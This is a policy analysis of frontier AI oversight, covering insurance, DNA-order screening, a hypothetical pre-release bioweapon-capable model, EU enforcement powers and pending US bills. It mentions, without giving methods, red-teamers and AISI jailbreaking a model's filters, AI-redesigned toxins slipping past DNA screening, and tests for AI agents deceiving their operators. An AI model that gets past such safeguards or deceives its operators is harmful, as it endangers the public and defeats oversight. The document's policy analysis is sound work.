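Insurance would make the most difference for small developers. A start-up with $500 million in assets can lose no more than that in a disaster that costs $20 billion, while its insurer could lose much more. But the premium could keep the start-up out of the market, especially since insurers have no claims history and would probably charge extra for the uncertainty.

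A government that made AI developers insure against terrorism would probably end up carrying much of the risk, because insurers are reluctant to cover deliberate mass violence. Britain set up a state-backed pool for terrorism insurance in 1993, after IRA bombings, and the United States created a federal backstop after the attacks of September 2001. Compulsory insurance would also do little unless courts held the developer liable for crimes committed with its model. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill from October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

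Competing developers could do some of the checking through a body like the Frontier Model Forum, as nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but American antitrust law makes companies wary of anything that looks like an agreement between rivals to hold back products. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill on cooperation against hostile threats and AI security risks. The amendment, published on GovInfo, takes its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 act that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats.

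Antitrust protection for companies that share jailbreaks would be easy to justify, because one company's discovery may protect another's users. Protection for agreements on release dates would be riskier, since companies could use safety as an excuse to delay a cheaper rival. Officials could approve such agreements one at a time. An industry body would have no power over a developer that refused to join.

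### Screening DNA orders

Some defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, need no access to a model. Many suppliers already check their orders, but a buyer rejected by one can try another. A law requiring every supplier to do so would make that harder, and an existing health or science agency could enforce it. Such a law is one of the two precautions in the survey by Williams and colleagues.

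AI can also help people get past the screening. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to redesign known toxins, and that screening software missed many of the altered sequences. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, but the updated software still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening also doesn't stop someone who can grow a pathogen from a natural sample, because they don't need to order DNA.

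Testers who find that a new model is good at disguising dangerous DNA sequences can tell the companies that screen DNA orders what to look for. Otherwise, the companies would have to learn this from customers' orders.

### A dangerous model a month before release

In a hypothetical case, a developer finds on 1 March that its new closed model gives substantial help with a known biological weapon when its filters are turned off. The filters block most of these requests, but the company's red-teamers have got past them twice. The company plans to release the model on 31 March and expects a rival to launch a similar one in April.

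Under a voluntary agreement, the company calls AISI on 3 March and sends an unprotected copy of the model. AISI's scientists confirm the danger by 12 March, and three days later its red team has a universal jailbreak. Officials begin warning health authorities and DNA suppliers. The company sends repaired filters on 26 March, but a proper retest would take two weeks, until 9 April. AISI can ask the company to wait nine days. A cautious company would agree, but one more worried about its rival might release the model unchecked, or might never have called AISI.

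If AISI had statutory powers, it could test the model on the same dates, but it or a minister could order the company to wait for the retest. The order would matter only if the company would not have waited anyway, in which case it could prevent the release of a model that still gave dangerous help. If the retest found that an expert could break the new filters in seven hours instead of ten minutes, somebody would have to decide whether that was good enough. An American company could also launch at home on 31 March and withhold the model only in Britain, which would do little to protect Britain from an epidemic that started elsewhere.

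California's disclosure law would not require the company to report its discovery as an incident, because nobody has been hurt. The company would have to follow its own framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model. If it broke its framework to launch on time, it could face a $1 million fine. That would not deter a company that stood to lose $10 million for every day of delay, although the bad publicity might. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would know by 8 March, and congressional leaders by 10 March if officials acted at once. The bill is about reporting, but the department also runs export controls, which the government reportedly used in June to make Anthropic suspend a model.

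A licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act might learn of the problem on 5 March and conclude on 14 March that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The auditor would then have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. If the secretary issued a provisional order on 20 March, it could last until 4 May, and a final order could add another 90 days, leaving ample time for repairs. But the auditor might judge the danger serious but not imminent, because the model was still inside the company and had filters. In that case, the bill would not require a referral, and the company that paid the auditor could go ahead.

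### Europe's enforcement powers

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States without creating a separate agency. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act requires developers to test and report on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and to reduce that risk. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

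Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if the documents are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

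A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it sells a model, as it would under a licensing system, so it could still release a dangerous model before the evaluation. But it knows in advance that the Commission may make it hand over the model and fine it for ignoring the result, powers that British testers don't have.

EU countries run their own intelligence services and keep most secret knowledge about attackers and weapons to themselves, so the Commission must rely on national governments for information that British and American testers can draw on. Britain's AISI has access to such knowledge but can't compel a company to cooperate, whereas the Commission's AI Office has the legal powers to do so. In a joint test, AISI could supply the expertise and the Commission could require the company to fix the problems found, though Britain would have to trust the Commission with sensitive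 findings.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving similar work to several different departments:

| Proposal | Stage | Who would act | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and sent to two committees | Commerce Department | Suspend or restrict it temporarily |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November 2026, with the bill to follow | Federal officials | Stop it in an emergency |
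| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House on 25 June 2026 | Commerce Department | Require reports about it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Homeland Security Department | Order the developer to slow, suspend or shut it down |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Energy Department | Require testing before release |
| Sanders bill | Unveiled on 23 September 2026 | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban superintelligence and police the industry |

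LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan as its leading sponsors. The bill grew out of their Great American AI Act draft and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also need the continuous assessment.

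Under Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company with $3 billion in revenue could build one of the world's most dangerous models without continuous auditing. The Act's thresholds protect small firms from expensive rules, but a pathogen made with the help of a small firm's model could be just as deadly. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by rule, according to Trahan's summary, which includes no power to lower them. The Act also counts spending on security and evaluation towards the spending thresholds, so heavy spending on safety would bring a company slightly closer to the stricter rules.

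The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, a much lower threshold than the 1,000 deaths in Britain's risk register. For weapons, the bill counts only help that isn't otherwise publicly available, which makes marginal risk the legal test. A developer could argue that all the information its model provided about a pathogen was in published papers, even if the model had saved the attacker years of finding and understanding them.

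The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over the 45 days of a provisional order, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

Under the FRONTIER Act, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would replace part of the government's current informal veto with a published procedure and a right of appeal. Officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as export policy. The clause would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same week, which would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action. Rep.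 Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) says the department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If both bills passed unchanged, a developer could cite the FRONTIER Act to challenge a Homeland Security order.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the act's definitions establishes the office that would run most of it, an under secretary of commerce for AI security. The under secretary would have 180 days to write all the required rules, including those on the minimum content of a safety framework and the licensing of auditors. A new official with few staff might have to copy much of this from developers' existing practices.

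States and Congress also disagree about who should make the rules. The June draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years. ARI's president told Roll Call that the draft would turn the present floor into a federal ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The narrower July bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, though state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

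Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer took the opposite approach in the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside checks and give the government targeted emergency powers, while leaving states free to go further. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the wording. The wording matters because an emergency power that officials can use only after an attack has begun would not help with a dangerous release.

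Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were discussing a bill in September that would make AI companies demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also give the government power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Hashim considered Anthropic's leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

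Two other proposals rely more on government testers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department begin standardised tests within 90 days, some of them classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has the secure buildings and much of the expertise. Senator Cantwell released principles in October that would combine NIST standards with continuous testing by officials and private groups, but they left enforcement for later. An aide said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while private testers might be able to check whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division fits the record of joint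 tests fairly well, since the government's clearest contribution to them concerned nuclear weapons.

### The case for a dedicated regulator

A company may now have to deal with the NSA, the Commerce Department, several states and the EU, and each can assume that another has checked for biological risks. Parliament or Congress could more easily hold a single regulator responsible. That regulator could also offer specialists a career, keep a record of every developer's past failures and apply the same standard to all developers.

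The best reason to create a new agency may be independence from the department that promotes the industry. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is supposed to test American models and also serve as the industry's main contact in government. Britain's technology department pursues both AI investment and AI safety. The United States once had the same conflict in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress broke it up in 1974 and moved regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

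Few current proposals call for a new agency. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a plan for a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, but the plan also permanently bans superintelligence, so a legislator who wants the regulator would have to accept the ban too. In a September letter to the Senate, which appears in ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to add their own rules, but not for a new agency. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, even OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, which would require someone to issue the licences but not necessarily a new agency.

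A new regulator might also take too long to set up. Britain gave its online safety law to Ofcom, a communications regulator with two decades of experience, and the first main duties on illegal content still took effect about 17 months after the law passed in October 2023. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. A new body would first have to find a chief executive, offices and security-cleared scientists, many of whom it would probably hire from AISI or CAISI.

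A government could start the work inside an existing department and separate the regulator later, as the United States did with nuclear power. But Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and took 28 years to break it up.
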